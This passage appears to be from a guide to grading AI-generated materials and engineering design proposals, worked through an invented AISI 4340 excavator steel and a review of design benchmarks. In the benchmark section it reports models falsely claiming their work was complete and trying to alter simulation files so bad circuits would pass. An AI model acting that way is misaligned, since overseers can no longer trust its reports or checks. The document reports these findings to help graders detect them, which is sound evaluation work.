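Carbon has the strongest effect on this hardening, but other elements contribute. The carbon equivalent combines them in one number. According to TWI's *What is the difference between the various carbon equivalent formulae*, Dearden and O'Neill proposed a formula of this kind in about 1940 to predict a steel's strength and how hard it becomes near a weld. The International Institute of Welding adopted a simpler version in 1967:

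CE = C + Mn/6 + (Cr + Mo + V)/5 + (Ni + Cu)/15

Every element is in weight per cent. The invented proposal lists no vanadium or copper, so the grader can start by taking both as zero:

CE = 0.40 + 0.70/6 + (0.80 + 0.25)/5 + 1.80/15 = 0.40 + 0.117 + 0.210 + 0.120 ≈ 0.85

The wrong iron figure doesn't affect the result, because iron is not in the formula. Any copper would raise the result slightly. PMPA, a trade association for companies that machine metal parts, warns that such extra elements can add up in steel made from scrap.

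PMPA advises that steels with a carbon equivalent of up to 0.35 generally need no heating before or after welding. In its experience of maintenance work, preheating helped steels between 0.35 and 0.55, and welders usually heated steels above 0.55 both before and after welding. *Carbon equivalent calculator*, an Australian guide, says that steels between 0.45 and 0.60 normally need preheating. The excavator steel has a carbon equivalent of 0.85, well above all of these levels, so the claim that mechanics can weld it without preheating conflicts with the composition given in the same document.

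Whether a weld will crack in this way depends on more than the carbon equivalent. ISO's *Welding* (2004) compares four standard methods for avoiding these cracks, which also account for the thickness of the metal, the heat of the weld and the amount of hydrogen. Thin sheet might tolerate a higher carbon equivalent than thick plate, but an excavator arm is thick. A writer could still defend an unusual welding claim by naming a special process and citing test results, but the model did neither.

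The grader also needs to check that the formula suits the steel. TWI says another formula, Pcm, is generally for modern pipeline steels with no more than about 0.11 per cent carbon. *Carbon equivalent calculator* works out both values for a plate with 0.18 per cent carbon. The plate's carbon equivalent is 0.467, which puts it among the steels that normally need preheating, but its Pcm is only 0.282. Someone who compared the Pcm with PMPA's limit of 0.35 would conclude that the plate needed no heating. Both calculations would be correct, but that limit is meant for the carbon equivalent. The excavator steel has a Pcm of 0.53, which would also make it look easier to weld than it is.

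### A slip or a contradiction

The excavator proposal has two inconsistencies. Its composition adds up to 101.0 instead of 100, and it makes a claim about welding that the composition contradicts. The grader can judge how serious each one is by correcting it and checking what else in the document has to change. Changing the iron from 96.8 to 95.8 corrects the total and affects nothing else. The foundry would make the same steel, since specifications usually list iron as "balance", meaning whatever is left. The wrong total is therefore a slip that the writer can fix in seconds.

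A slip is harmless only if the grader can tell what the writer meant. If the proposal had listed 4.0 per cent carbon instead of 0.40, the total would be wrong by 3.6, and a foundry that followed it would produce brittle cast iron. A metallurgist would guess that the decimal point was misplaced, but somebody without that knowledge might not. Even a harmless slip is some evidence that the model did not check its work, although it is very little evidence of whether the design is good.

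Changing one figure would not fix the welding claim, because the elements that make this kind of steel strong also make it hard to weld. If the designer removed every element except the carbon and iron, the carbon equivalent would still be 0.40, above PMPA's limit for welding without additional heating. Cutting the carbon to 0.10 per cent and keeping the rest would lower the carbon equivalent only to about 0.55, and the steel would lose much of the hardness that its strength depends on.

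The customer's requirements determine whether such a contradiction rules out the design. If the customer had never mentioned welding, the writer could replace the sentence with instructions for preheating, and the steel might be a sensible choice. But this customer needs repairs without preheating, so the designer would have to choose a very different steel or persuade the customer to bolt on replacement parts instead of welding them. A rubric might deduct a mark for accuracy because of the iron figure, but it should make the welding requirement a gating criterion.

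### How often models break stated limits

*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines which mistakes models make when they design things. Its benchmark, EngDesign, has 101 tasks in nine fields, including robotics, structures, control systems and analogue circuits, but not alloys. Each task describes a goal and its limits. For example, the goal might be a controller that keeps a stirred tank at the right temperature. Many controllers would work, so a program simulates each design and measures what it does.

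The program reports whether the design passed and gives it a score out of 100. The tasks have 473 scored items in total, so a design that meets only some of its requirements can earn partial credit. The model gives its reasoning separately from its final design values, and the simulation uses only the values. This makes the test much harder to pass through good writing alone, but a model could still pass with an explanation that contradicts its design.

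Guo and colleagues also labelled by hand the mistakes in three models' failed answers. The invented proposal for the excavator steel has two of the faults they identified. One is constraint violation, where a design breaks a limit stated in the task. The other is over-reliance on prior knowledge, where a model uses a memorised or textbook solution without adapting it to the task. AISI 4340 is a textbook answer to a request for a strong steel, and the model did not adapt it to a customer who needs to weld it cold.

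| Type of mistake | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing engineering knowledge | 33.3% | 31.9% | 30.7% |
| Constraint violation | 25.2% | 31.9% | 36.0% |
| Over-reliance on prior knowledge | 18.8% | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Invented content | 12.6% | 12.4% | 13.2% |
| Wrong calculation | 9.0% | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| Other | 0.9% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The table shows shares of all the labels, and one answer could have several. Guo and colleagues assigned 111 labels to o4-mini's 70 failed tasks. About 28 of those labels were constraint violations, so roughly 40 per cent of its failed designs broke a stated limit, more than the table seems to suggest. Wrong calculations were the rarest named mistake for all three models, so a grader who only repeated the arithmetic would have missed most of what was wrong.

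These scores are out of date. The best model in 2025, OpenAI's o3, passed 34 per cent of attempts, and no model passed any attempt at an analogue circuit. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026), which has 50 circuit tasks from 17 chip designers, reports that Claude Fable 5 passed 78 per cent. The two results are not directly comparable, because the tasks are different and the newer models had two hours and a circuit simulator for testing their designs. Tools and feedback had already helped some of the older models. With ten rounds of simulation feedback, o3 reached nearly 60 per cent on a subset of EngDesign, but it still failed the analogue circuits.

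*RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 61 of the EngDesign tasks. The researchers raised its score by 4.9 points without changing the model, by improving the prompts, tools and memory around it. Some of the gain may be specific to those tasks, because the researchers also used them to choose the improvements. Still, the result shows that a design score depends on this setup as well as on the model.

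Newer models rarely submit something a program cannot read, but they still miss stated limits. In *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench*, 1,388 of the 2,250 attempts failed. The checking program rejected only 24 for breaking the rules on what a circuit file may contain. The other 1,364 failed the electrical tests, sometimes because the circuit did the wrong thing and sometimes because it narrowly missed one limit.

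*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on tasks in professional engineering software. In the tasks that asked for the best design within certain constraints, a design that broke any constraint scored zero. Of 231 attempts, 169 scored zero. The best model overall, Claude Opus 5, scored 44.7 out of 100 on the whole benchmark, and in 74 per cent of its failures it had reported that the work was finished. In one failed attempt, an AI gave a mounting hole a purpose that didn't match the circuit board it came from, then reported that it had met every requirement. Graders therefore still need to check the limits when an AI claims in a proposal that its design meets them.

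### What software can check

Software is well suited to most of the checks on the excavator steel. A short program can add up the composition, convert between weight and atomic per cent, compare figures with limits and calculate a carbon equivalent. It will do this the same way for every proposal, while a tired grader might not. *Engineering as Code* (2026) describes a way of writing hardware designs so that a program can check them against rules. The researchers planted 15 violations, and the program caught all of them without a false alarm. The test was small, and such a program can only catch the kinds of fault that somebody has written a rule for.

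Running without an error is a much weaker test than meeting the requirements. In *SimuVerity* (2026), six AI systems built models in Simulink, software that engineers use to simulate machines and their controls. They delivered a file in 84 per cent of attempts, and the file ran in 69 per cent, but only 48 per cent passed the basic engineering checks. Similarly, a steel proposal can have every field filled in and every number correctly formatted but still describe the wrong steel.

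The model should also have no access to the program. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* reports that models tried to change the files that describe how a chip's components respond to temperature, which would have made a bad circuit look good. The benchmark now runs its tests on a separate system that receives only the finished circuit. For an alloy, the simplest similar safeguard is for the reviewers to calculate the carbon equivalent from the composition themselves and ignore any value the model gives.

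Volkov, Sultimov and colleagues (2026), in *SteelAgent*, show how to keep calculations apart from a model's interpretation of them. In their system, a language model decides which tool to use and explains the result, while separate programs calculate quantities such as the carbon equivalent and predict the steel's strength. Volkov and colleagues recommend recording the composition, the formula and the output, so that an engineer can check the calculation without relying on the explanation. They add that the software must state what it does about elements that are missing from the list. A record for the excavator steel might look like this:

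| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs, weight per cent | C 0.40, Mn 0.70, Cr 0.80, Mo 0.25, Ni 1.80 |
| Assumption | V and Cu are zero because the proposal does not list them |
| Formula | C + Mn/6 + (Cr + Mo + V)/5 + (Ni + Cu)/15 |
| Output | 0.85 |
| Model's explanation | "The moderate carbon content allows welding without preheating." |

The steel and the explanation are both invented. Because the record is split into separate lines, an engineer can accept the first four and reject the fifth. If the model had put everything into one paragraph, a reader might have taken the correct calculation as support for the wrong conclusion.

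### When the figures agree but the proposal is wrong

Volkov and colleagues also give a good example of how a careful calculation can produce a wrong answer. For AISI 4340 after quenching and tempering, their system predicts a tensile strength of 1,746 megapascals, with a range of 1,546 to 1,945. Yield strength is lower than tensile strength, so the prediction is compatible with the yield strength of 1,500 megapascals claimed for the excavator steel, provided the steel is properly heat-treated.

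Ranges of this kind should contain the measured strength 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers tested a prediction method on steels picked at random from their data, 91.0 per cent of measurements fell inside the range. But some of the training data came from the same laboratories and databases as the test steels. When the researchers instead held back all the data from one source at a time and tested on that, only 37.6 per cent fell inside. The ranges were hardly any wider, so an engineer could not have told from them that the predictions were less reliable. The steel in a proposal could therefore be too weak even if the proposal copies the prediction correctly, uses the right units and shows that it meets the customer's limit.

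A proposal's figures can also agree because they all come from the same wrong assumption. If the writer underestimates the load on the excavator's arm, the required strength, the thickness and the weight will agree with each other and all be wrong. Agreement becomes less informative as models get better at arithmetic. A model with a calculator can easily make an invented composition add up to 100.0% and adjust an invented strength to meet the limit.

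Suppose the model corrects the iron to 95.8, and the customer agrees to let the mechanics preheat the arm. All the figures in the proposal now agree. But steels with a yield strength of 1,500 megapascals tend to crack when corrosion releases hydrogen at their surface, and an excavator spends much of its time in wet mud. Comparing the proposal's figures would not reveal this danger, so a grader would have to know about it already.

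## Finding missing processing information

The invented excavator proposal would lack a heat treatment even if its figures were corrected. Depending on the heat treatment, a steel of that composition can have the claimed yield strength of 1,500 megapascals or less than a third of that. To tell whether a proposal omits something important, a grader needs to know which steps the promised properties depend on.

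### One composition, very different properties

The invented composition closely matches AISI 4340, whose properties are well documented. The first two rows of the table below come from Machinery's Handbook, and the third comes from Compraco, a steel dealer.

| Treatment | Tensile strength, MPa | Yield strength, MPa | Elongation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annealed: heated to 810 °C and cooled slowly | 745 | 472 | 22.0% |
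| Normalised: heated to 870 °C and cooled in air | 1,279 | 862 | 12.2% |
| Quenched in oil from 800 °C and tempered at 540 °C | 1,207 | 1,145 | 14.2% |

Changing the tempering temperature changes the properties again. Total Materia's *SAE 4340 Structural and constructional steels* suggests tempering at 649 °C for a tensile strength of 862 to 1,034 megapascals, and at 441 °C for 1,379 to 1,517. The steel stretches less as it gets stronger. Princeton's *4340 Steel, Alloy Steels* gives a range from 980 megapascals with 21 per cent elongation to 1,960 megapascals with 11 per cent.

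The normalised steel and the steel tempered at 540 °C have similar tensile strengths, but their yield strengths differ by almost 300 megapascals. Yield strength matters more for an excavator arm because the arm must not bend permanently. A proposal that gave only the tensile strength could describe either steel. A supplier who received only the composition could deliver annealed bars, which would match the order but have about a third of the strength the customer needs.

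The handbook values also cast doubt on the claim of "high toughness". In Compraco's figures, a yield strength of 1,500 megapascals falls between the values for tempering at 315 and 425 °C. Steel tempered at those two temperatures absorbs only 14 to 16 joules in an Izod test, in which a swinging hammer breaks a notched bar. Steel tempered at a lower or higher temperature absorbs more. The model's claims may reflect a treatment that makes the steel strong or one that makes it tough, but probably not one that does both.

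According to SAE's *Mechanical Properties of Heat Treated Wrought Steels* (2011), steels that have hardened all the way through and been tempered to the same hardness have roughly the same tensile strength, whatever their composition. Designers pay for nickel and chromium largely because these elements help a thick piece of steel harden all the way through.

### What the martensite temperature tells a grader

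When steel is hot enough, its crystals change into a form called austenite, which can dissolve the carbon. If the steel then cools fast enough, the austenite turns into martensite, the hard, distorted crystal that gives quenched steel its strength. In 1965, the metallurgist K. W. Andrews published a linear formula that estimates the temperature at which martensite starts to form, in degrees Celsius, from the composition in weight per cent:

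Mₛ = 539 − 423C − 30.4Mn − 17.7Ni − 12.1Cr − 7.5Mo

For the excavator steel, this gives:

Mₛ = 539 − 169.2 − 21.3 − 31.9 − 9.7 − 1.9 ≈ 305 °C

The quench therefore has to take the steel from about 800 °C to 305 °C (Mₛ) before softer structures can form. It then has to continue, because more austenite turns into martensite as the temperature falls. A common approximation for the share of austenite transformed by temperature T is 1 − exp(−0.011(Mₛ − T)). This gives only 68 per cent at 200 °C but about 96 per cent at 20 °C, so an ordinary quench to room temperature should work.

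A grader can use these numbers to catch a bad instruction. If a proposal claimed that a molten salt bath at 350 °C would turn this steel into martensite, the grader would know that the bath was too hot, because the formula can be wrong by ten or twenty degrees but not usually by 45. If the proposal moved the part straight from a bath at 200 °C to the tempering furnace, the grader could ask what happened to the remaining third of the austenite.

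But the formula has no term for time. It also gives 305 °C for an annealed bar of the same steel, even though the bar cooled too slowly to form any martensite. The result is the temperature the steel has to cool to, not how fast it has to cool, and the required cooling rate is hardest to reach in the middle of a thick piece.

In *Mechanical Properties and Hardenability*, the steel supplier EMJ Metals measured how much thickness matters for AISI 4142, a similar steel without the nickel. After an oil quench and tempering at 540 °C, a bar about 13 mm across has a yield strength of 1,110 megapascals, while a bar about 100 mm across has only 684. Andrews's formula gives about 320 °C for a typical 4142, close to the figure for the excavator steel, so it doesn't show this loss of strength. The nickel in 4340 helps it harden to a greater depth, so a thick bar should lose less strength, but the grader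 still needs to know how thick the arm is.

The grader should also check the size of the bar that a quoted strength came from. EMJ's tempering charts for steels like these use bars about 13 mm across, thin enough to quench thoroughly. A model could copy a figure correctly from such a chart but apply it to a part several times as thick. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Steel Bars, Selection Guide, Composition, and Mechanical Properties* avoids this problem by listing the section sizes and strengths each steel is approved for, with a separate table for parts that cool at the rate of an oil quench.

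The formula doesn't help with tempering either, where the right temperature depends partly on how well the quench worked. For a tensile strength of 965 to 1,103 megapascals, Total Materia suggests 538 °C for quenched steel with a Rockwell C hardness of 47 to 49, but 635 °C if the hardness is 56 to 58. Good instructions therefore include a target hardness so the heat treater can adjust the temperature.

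### A checklist for the processing route

A complete heat treatment takes only a couple of sentences to describe. Total Materia's *AISI 4340 Structural and constructional steels* gives one for 4340. The heat treater holds the steel at 815 ± 15 °C for at least 30 minutes, quenches it in oil, tempers it at 425 ± 8 °C for two hours, lets it cool in air, and then repeats the tempering. By Compraco's figures, this would leave the excavator steel below the claimed 1,500 megapascals, but a grader can find that out only if the tempering temperature is given.

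Heat treatment is only one part of the processing route. The table lists what a grader should look for, using the excavator steel as the example.

| Part of the route | What the proposal should give | What a wrong guess could change |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Form and purity, such as scrap or refined metal | Copper and tin from scrap can crack the steel during forging |
| Melting or synthesis | Method, such as melting in air or in a vacuum | Trapped gas and impurities give cracks a place to start |
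| Forming | Casting, forging or rolling, with temperatures and the amount of shaping | The steel may be coarse-grained, or tougher in one direction than another |
| Heat treatment | Temperature and time for every step | Yield strength can be anywhere from about 470 to over 1,500 MPa |
| Cooling | Oil, water or air, and the thickness of the part | The middle of a thick part may stay soft |
| Atmosphere | Air, vacuum or a controlled gas | The surface can lose carbon and become soft |
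| Final state | Hardness, structure and surface finish | The foundry cannot tell whether the treatment worked |
| Test conditions | Size and position of the test piece, temperature and loading speed | A strength measured near the surface may not apply to the centre |

The atmosphere used during heat treatment is particularly easy to forget. It matters because hot air attacks the surface of steel, and NIST notes that heat treatment should usually preserve a part's shape, dimensions and surface as nearly as possible. The steelmaker Crucible's data sheet, *AISI 4340 Alloy Steel*, specifies hardening in a vacuum or a controlled atmosphere. It also gives a maximum cooling rate for annealing of 30 °C an hour, which is more precise than "cool slowly".

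No proposal can include everything, so the grader has to decide which omissions matter. For each one, the grader can ask whether a competent laboratory would have to guess the missing information, and whether a different guess would change the result. If a proposal omits the holding time at 815 °C but names a published heat-treatment standard that gives it, the laboratory doesn't have to guess. If there is no such standard and the laboratory has to choose between 40 and 50 minutes, the steel will come out much the same either way. If the proposal omits the tempering temperature, the laboratory has to guess it, and the steel's strength depends on the guess. An omission like that should fail a proposal that claims to be ready for the foundry.

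The same omission can be more serious for one alloy than for another. An experienced heat treater who knows the steel is 4340 and the required strength can look up a tempering temperature. That is harder for the excavator steel, because Total Materia lists temperatures only up to a tensile strength of 1,517 megapascals and doesn't recommend 4340 for anything stronger. For a new alloy, there is no list, and the writer may be the only person with any basis for choosing a temperature.

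A general label such as "heat-treated" is not much more useful than no processing information. In *Modeling High Entropy Alloys' Mechanical Property through Natural Language-Derived Descriptors*, Hsiao, Liu and Reinhart (2026) trained a program to predict the hardness of alloys from their composition and the test temperature. When they added a full description of each alloy's processing, taken from the original paper, the mean squared error fell by about 18 per cent. When they added only labels such as "heat-treated" or "quenched", the predictions became worse than with no processing information, probably because the labels gave the program more chances to find false patterns. A human reader is unlikely to be misled in the same way, but "heat-treated" could describe all three steels in the first table.

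### What specialists expect a recipe to include

The necessary details depend on the material. *Large Language Models for High-Entropy Alloys* lists the heat-treatment schedule, impurity levels, specimen form and test protocol as necessary. For a corrosion test, it adds the surface preparation, reference electrode and rate at which the voltage changes. According to the review, incomplete or incorrect processing routes are among the most common errors models make about these alloys, along with invented references and false statements about crystal structure. The missing or wrong details are typically temperatures, holding times and the way the metal cools.

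Atomic layer deposition, a way of growing very thin films for microchips and energy devices, has a much shorter list. The operator lets a gas called the precursor into a chamber, where it reacts with a surface until there is nothing left for it to react with. The operator flushes the chamber, then lets in a second gas, the co-reactant, which reacts with the new layer. After another flush, the operator repeats the cycle until the film is thick enough. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools*, lists the operator's choices: the two gases, the temperature, and the lengths of the two doses and two flushes.

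In *Benchmarking large language models for materials synthesis* (Yanguas-Gil, Dearing and colleagues, 2024), seven specialists graded answers from GPT-4o, now an old model, to 70 questions about atomic layer deposition. On a scale of 1 to 5, the answers averaged 3.9 for accuracy but 3.6 for specificity. Some were correct but too vague, for example giving a range for the thickness added per cycle where a specialist would expect a precise value. The model also tended to list co-reactants as if they were interchangeable. For aluminium oxide, water and ozone add different thicknesses per cycle, so a laboratory that had to pick one could end up with the wrong film. Accuracy scores alone would have shown little of this missing detail.

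Newer models are better at filling such gaps. Yanguas-Gil reports a test in which models wrote commands for a deposition machine. GPT-4o scored a perfect 1.0 when the request named the gases, but 0.72 when it named only the film and the model had to work out the chemistry. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, scored 0.96 on the harder version. The models did worse on processes that are rare in the literature and on counterintuitive chemistry, such as using an oxidising gas to grow a pure metal.

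In another experiment, an AI agent tried to find the shortest doses that would still cover the surface of a simulated film. It almost always reported success, and the growth was close to the maximum, but its doses varied widely across ten runs, even from the same starting point. Much of this variation would not harm the film, because once the surface is covered, a longer dose only wastes gas and time. A dose that was too short, however, would leave the film thinner than planned.

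An alloy grader can use the same method by asking a model for the same processing route several times. If the tempering temperature for one strength and thickness varies from 250 to 550 °C, probably none of the answers has a good basis. If the holding time varies from 40 to 50 minutes, the grader can ignore the difference.

### Gaps in the published recipes

Models may leave out processing details because the published work they learn from does. *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets of recipes that earlier researchers had extracted from papers by computer, one covering reactions between solids and the other reactions in solution. More than 92 per cent of the records in the first and 98 per cent in the second lacked essential parameters, such as the heating temperature, duration or mixing medium.

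These percentages describe the datasets and not necessarily the papers. Kim and colleagues mainly blame extraction errors, in which a program missed a concentration, recorded the wrong temperature or put the steps in the wrong order. They used GPT-4o to extract about 17,000 recipes from the papers into a new collection, the Open Materials Guide. The experts who checked ten of these recipes rated their completeness 4.2 out of 5 on average. Better extraction can evidently recover a lot, but some details are missing from the papers themselves. One recipe in the new collection lists a flask with the note that the paper gave no specific details, and the review of high-entropy alloys also cites incomplete processing data in published reports as a problem.

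A model trained on thousands of papers that omit holding times may learn to write recipes without them. The weaker results on rare deposition processes fit this explanation. So does another result from Kim and colleagues, who showed models similar recipes before asking for a new one. With five examples, the average score of OpenAI's o3-mini rose from about 3.8 to 4.0 out of 5. But a language model did the grading, and the score covered the whole recipe, so the gain may have had little to do with missing parameters.

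Gaps in the literature can't be the whole explanation, though. Complete heat treatments for 4340 are easy to find, and a model that omits one was probably trained on several. It may have written the kind of answer the prompt seemed to call for. A grader can test this by asking a follow-up question about the heat treatment. If the model then gives a suitable temperature with a sound reason, it had the knowledge but left it out. A poor answer may mean that the model lacks the knowledge. Showing that gaps in the literature cause gaps in the output would take a more expensive experiment, such as training two otherwise identical models on the same papers, one with the processing details removed.

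### Early concepts and invented details

A materials designer might object that this checklist is unfair to early ideas, since nobody expects a first sketch of an alloy to specify a furnace atmosphere, and requiring one could lead reviewers to reject a good idea. *Beyond designer's knowledge* (Liu, Polak and colleagues, 2024) provides some support for this objection. In that study, GPT-4 combined findings from 24 papers into about 2,100 ideas for alloys that stay strong and ductile at very low temperatures. One idea was to twist the metal back and forth, creating an internal structure that would help it deform without breaking in the cold. It closely matched the central idea of a paper published in *Science* in September 2023, five months after the model's training data ended.

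The match shows that a short concept can be useful, although one success picked out of 2,100 ideas is little evidence of the quality of the rest. Even this idea depended on a processing step, because without the twisting, nothing about the alloy would be new. Liu and colleagues also write that using such ideas in a design project requires a comprehensive plan covering processing, structure and properties.

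The grader should therefore judge a proposal by what it claims to be. A proposal presented as a concept can leave out the furnace atmosphere if it names the step that makes the concept work. If it also promises a yield strength of 1,500 megapascals, it must specify the heat treatment, because that strength depends on a particular treatment. The excavator proposal promises this strength without specifying the heat treatment, and calling it an early idea would not excuse the omission.

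The designer might also object that a checklist encourages models to invent details by taking off marks for every blank. This is a more serious problem, and the inventions can be hard to spot. For example, GPT-4o proposed cobalt nitrate as a precursor for growing cobalt oxide by atomic layer deposition. Cobalt nitrate is a real compound that contains the right metal, but Yanguas-Gil and colleagues found no report of anyone using it that way.

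Suppose three proposals for a new steel deal with tempering as follows:

| Instruction | Problem |
|---|---|
| "Temper the steel after quenching." | The foundry has to guess the temperature |
| "Temper at 372 °C for 110 minutes." | The writer gives no source or calculation |
| "The best temperature is unknown. Temper test bars at 300, 350, 400 and 450 °C, two hours each, and choose the toughest that reaches 1,400 MPa." | The foundry has to make and test four bars first |

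A rubric that only checks for a temperature and a time would favour the second instruction. A metallurgist should generally prefer the third, because although it uses up four test bars, the foundry would know what to do and how to choose. If the 372 °C is wrong, the foundry may not find out until it has treated a whole batch. To avoid rewarding invented figures, the rubric can give credit for an admitted gap with a plan to fill it, and none for an exact figure without a source. The third proposal would still fail a gate that required finished production instructions, but it could pass one that required only that the foundry could start work without guessing.

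## Testing the reasons given for a design choice

Suppose the excavator proposal now includes a full heat treatment, so a foundry could make the steel. The customer still doesn't know why the model chose this steel over others. If the customer asks, the model will almost certainly write a fluent paragraph of reasons, and a grader has to decide whether they support the choice. Designers have been developing ways to record their reasons since about 1970, and a grader can use these methods to work out what a good justification should contain.

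### Issues, options and criteria

In 1970, Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed a method called issue-based information systems (IBIS). Fischer, Lemke and colleagues (1996) describe how it works in *Making Argumentation Serve Design*. The designers write down each disputed question as an issue, then list the possible answers, called positions, and the arguments for and against each. The resolution records which positions they accepted and rejected. For the excavator arm, an issue might be how much carbon the steel should contain, with 0.40 and 0.20 per cent as positions. Less carbon would make the steel easier to weld but weaker.

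During the 1970s, teams tried to build IBIS systems for the United Nations, the West German parliament and several other public bodies, but none got past the pilot stage. Raymond McCall, one of Fischer's co-authors, identified two gaps in the method. Designers couldn't record that the answer to one question depends on the answer to another, and they left out questions that nobody disputed. Both gaps would matter when designing a steel. The right tempering temperature depends on the carbon content, and designers might never debate the choice of quenching oil, even though it affects whether a thick arm hardens all the way through.

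MacLean, Young and colleagues developed a notation called QOC (questions, options and criteria). Designers write down a question, list the options, and assess every option against the same criteria. This makes it harder to praise one option for its strength and another for its price without comparing them. The University of Cape Town's *MSc-IT Study Material* points out that the record also shows whether the designers considered and rejected an apparently better option or never thought of it.

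The table compares three steels the foundry could use for the excavator's arm, based on the customer's criteria. Maraging steel, the third option, gets its strength from tiny metallic particles instead of carbon, which makes it much easier to weld.

| Option | Yield strength of at least 1,400 MPa | Weldable without preheating | At most 2% nickel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed steel, 0.40% carbon | Yes, with the right tempering | No, carbon equivalent 0.85 | Yes |
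| Same steel with 0.20% carbon | Probably not | No, carbon equivalent 0.65 | Yes |
| Maraging steel, about 18% nickel | Yes | Usually | No |

Halving the carbon lowers the carbon equivalent by 0.20, to 0.65, but welders usually still heat steel at that level both before and after welding. The customer would get a weaker arm, and the mechanics would still have to preheat it.

None of the three options meets all three requirements. The customer may have to relax one requirement or pay for a search for a fourth option. The original proposal hid this problem by claiming that one steel could meet all three.

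### Four questions for a grader

Based on these methods, a grader can ask what alternatives the writer considered, what criteria the writer used to compare them, what evidence the writer relied on, and what would change the choice.

Here are two invented justifications for the excavator steel. The first is a single line:

"This composition offers an optimal balance of strength, toughness and weldability."

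The second is longer, and the data sheet it mentions is also invented:

"We chose 0.40 per cent carbon because a similar steel with 0.20 per cent has a yield strength of only 1,150 MPa in bars as thick as the arm, according to a supplier's data sheet. Mechanics would have to preheat either steel before welding, since the carbon equivalents are 0.85 and 0.65. If the customer can accept 1,100 MPa, we recommend 0.20 per cent, which is easier to weld."

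A grader who gives up to two marks for each question might score them like this:

| Question | One-line justification | Longer justification |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | 0: none | 1: one, but no other type of steel |
| Criteria | 1: three properties, no limits | 2: strength and welding, with figures |
| Evidence | 0: none | 1: a data sheet for the rejected steel, but none for the chosen one |
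| What would change the choice | 0: nothing | 2: a lower strength requirement |
| **Total** | **1 out of 8** | **6 out of 8** |

The one-line justification would apply to almost any steel. A grader can quickly spot such a sentence by imagining it in a proposal for a rival material. If it applies equally well there, it gives no reason to prefer the proposed material.

The longer justification is sound but incomplete. A specialist would expect the writer to mention maraging steel, if only to rule it out because of the nickel limit. The writer also needs to show that the 0.40 per cent steel reaches 1,400 MPa in a bar as thick as the arm. The grader has to check the data sheet, because if it lists the lower-carbon steel at 1,450 MPa, the main argument fails, however well it is written.

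Even with a good score for its reasons, the design fails the welding requirement because of the steel, and a gating criterion should reject it unless the customer relaxes that requirement. But the writer of the longer justification tells the customer that mechanics would have to preheat the arm, and the customer can act on that. *sudo L7* also has criteria for this kind of honest reporting. A customer who read only the one-line version might not discover the problem until the first repair cracked.

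### Expert wording without an expert's reasons

A grader can't tell a valid justification from an empty one by how professional it sounds. Topcu and colleagues showed this in February 2025 with their study of an unmanned military vehicle. They put their 52 requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude, and compared the answers with the expert document using MAUVE, a program that scores the similarity of two collections of text from 0 to 1. Every score was below 0.001 with the first two prompt styles, but the third raised them to 0.91 for GPT-4, 0.97 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.99 for Claude.

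The third style mainly added a limit on length, such as "no more than four sentences". This added no engineering knowledge, so the jump in similarity is very weak evidence of the designs' quality. Two researchers then independently compared Claude's answers with the expert text, and a third combined their notes into a list of three common faults.

One problem was that the model set requirements too early. The document was supposed to describe what the vehicle's users needed, before anybody chose a design. In more than half of its answers to 35 requests of this kind, the model set firm requirements without justification. For example, when the researchers requested a performance target for working with other forces, the expert limited the time for passing on target data. The model specified communication between vehicles at a range of 10 kilometres, a distance that was not in the request.

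Another fault was giving estimates without any basis. For example, the model estimated that one vehicle would cost $383 million, more than 600 times the expert's figure of $0.6 million. It estimated the cost of owning the whole fleet at $25 million, 1/140 of the expert's $3,500 million. These estimates contradict each other, since a single vehicle costs more than owning the fleet. This is partly excusable because the researchers sent each request separately, so the model did not have its other answer available. But anyone who assembles a proposal from separate answers runs the same risk.

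The model justified its price by writing that meeting the cost target would let the army buy as many vehicles as possible within its budget. That is true of any low price and doesn't explain why the price should be hundreds of millions of dollars. In the rationale for the ownership cost, the expert at least stated the assumption of 15 years of service in peacetime.

The third fault was overspecification, or adding demands that nobody needed. Asked for a logistics target, the model required the vehicle to operate for 96 hours without fresh supplies. It mentioned the time between failures, the time for repairs and the delays in getting parts in its rationale, but never connected them to the 96 hours. The expert used the same three quantities to calculate the share of time that the vehicle is ready for use, dividing the average time between failures by the sum of all three, and set a minimum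 of 80 per cent. A hurried grader might well have given the model credit just for mentioning the right terms.

These results come from one benchmark document and one answer to each request, and the researchers who looked for faults knew that a model had written the text. The models are also several generations old. The study is good evidence that expert wording can hide these faults, but it can't show how often they occur today.

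It also used a single expert answer as the standard, which can be unfair to the model. One request was for a "very brief" statement headed "Environmental". The expert wrote that the vehicle must comply with environmental laws and treaties, while the model wrote about heat, sandstorms and snow. Topcu and colleagues concede that the request was vague and that the model had found relevant information. Another expert might also have written about physical conditions.

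### Arguments the expert did not give

In *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 100 decisions about the structure of software from the programming sites Stack Overflow and GitHub, along with the problem each decision addressed and a human expert's reasons for it. They then gave five language models each problem and decision, and had them write the reasons.

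The researchers tried a plain prompt, one that took the model through advantages and disadvantages step by step, and a team of five AI agents that could search the web. They measured precision (the share of the model's arguments that matched one of the expert's) and recall (the share of the expert's arguments that the model also gave). The table shows averages for the five models.

| Method | Arguments per decision | Precision | Recall |
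|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 4.55 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Step by step | 5.77 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| Team of agents | 5.31 | 0.27 | 0.72 |

Precision here largely measures how much longer the model's list of arguments was than the expert's. A precision of 0.27 means that nearly three quarters of the model's arguments were absent from the expert's answer. But the experts gave only 1.98 arguments per decision on average, while the models gave 4.55 with the plain prompt. Even models that found every expert argument would therefore have had a precision of only 1.98 / 4.55, or 0.44, with that prompt.

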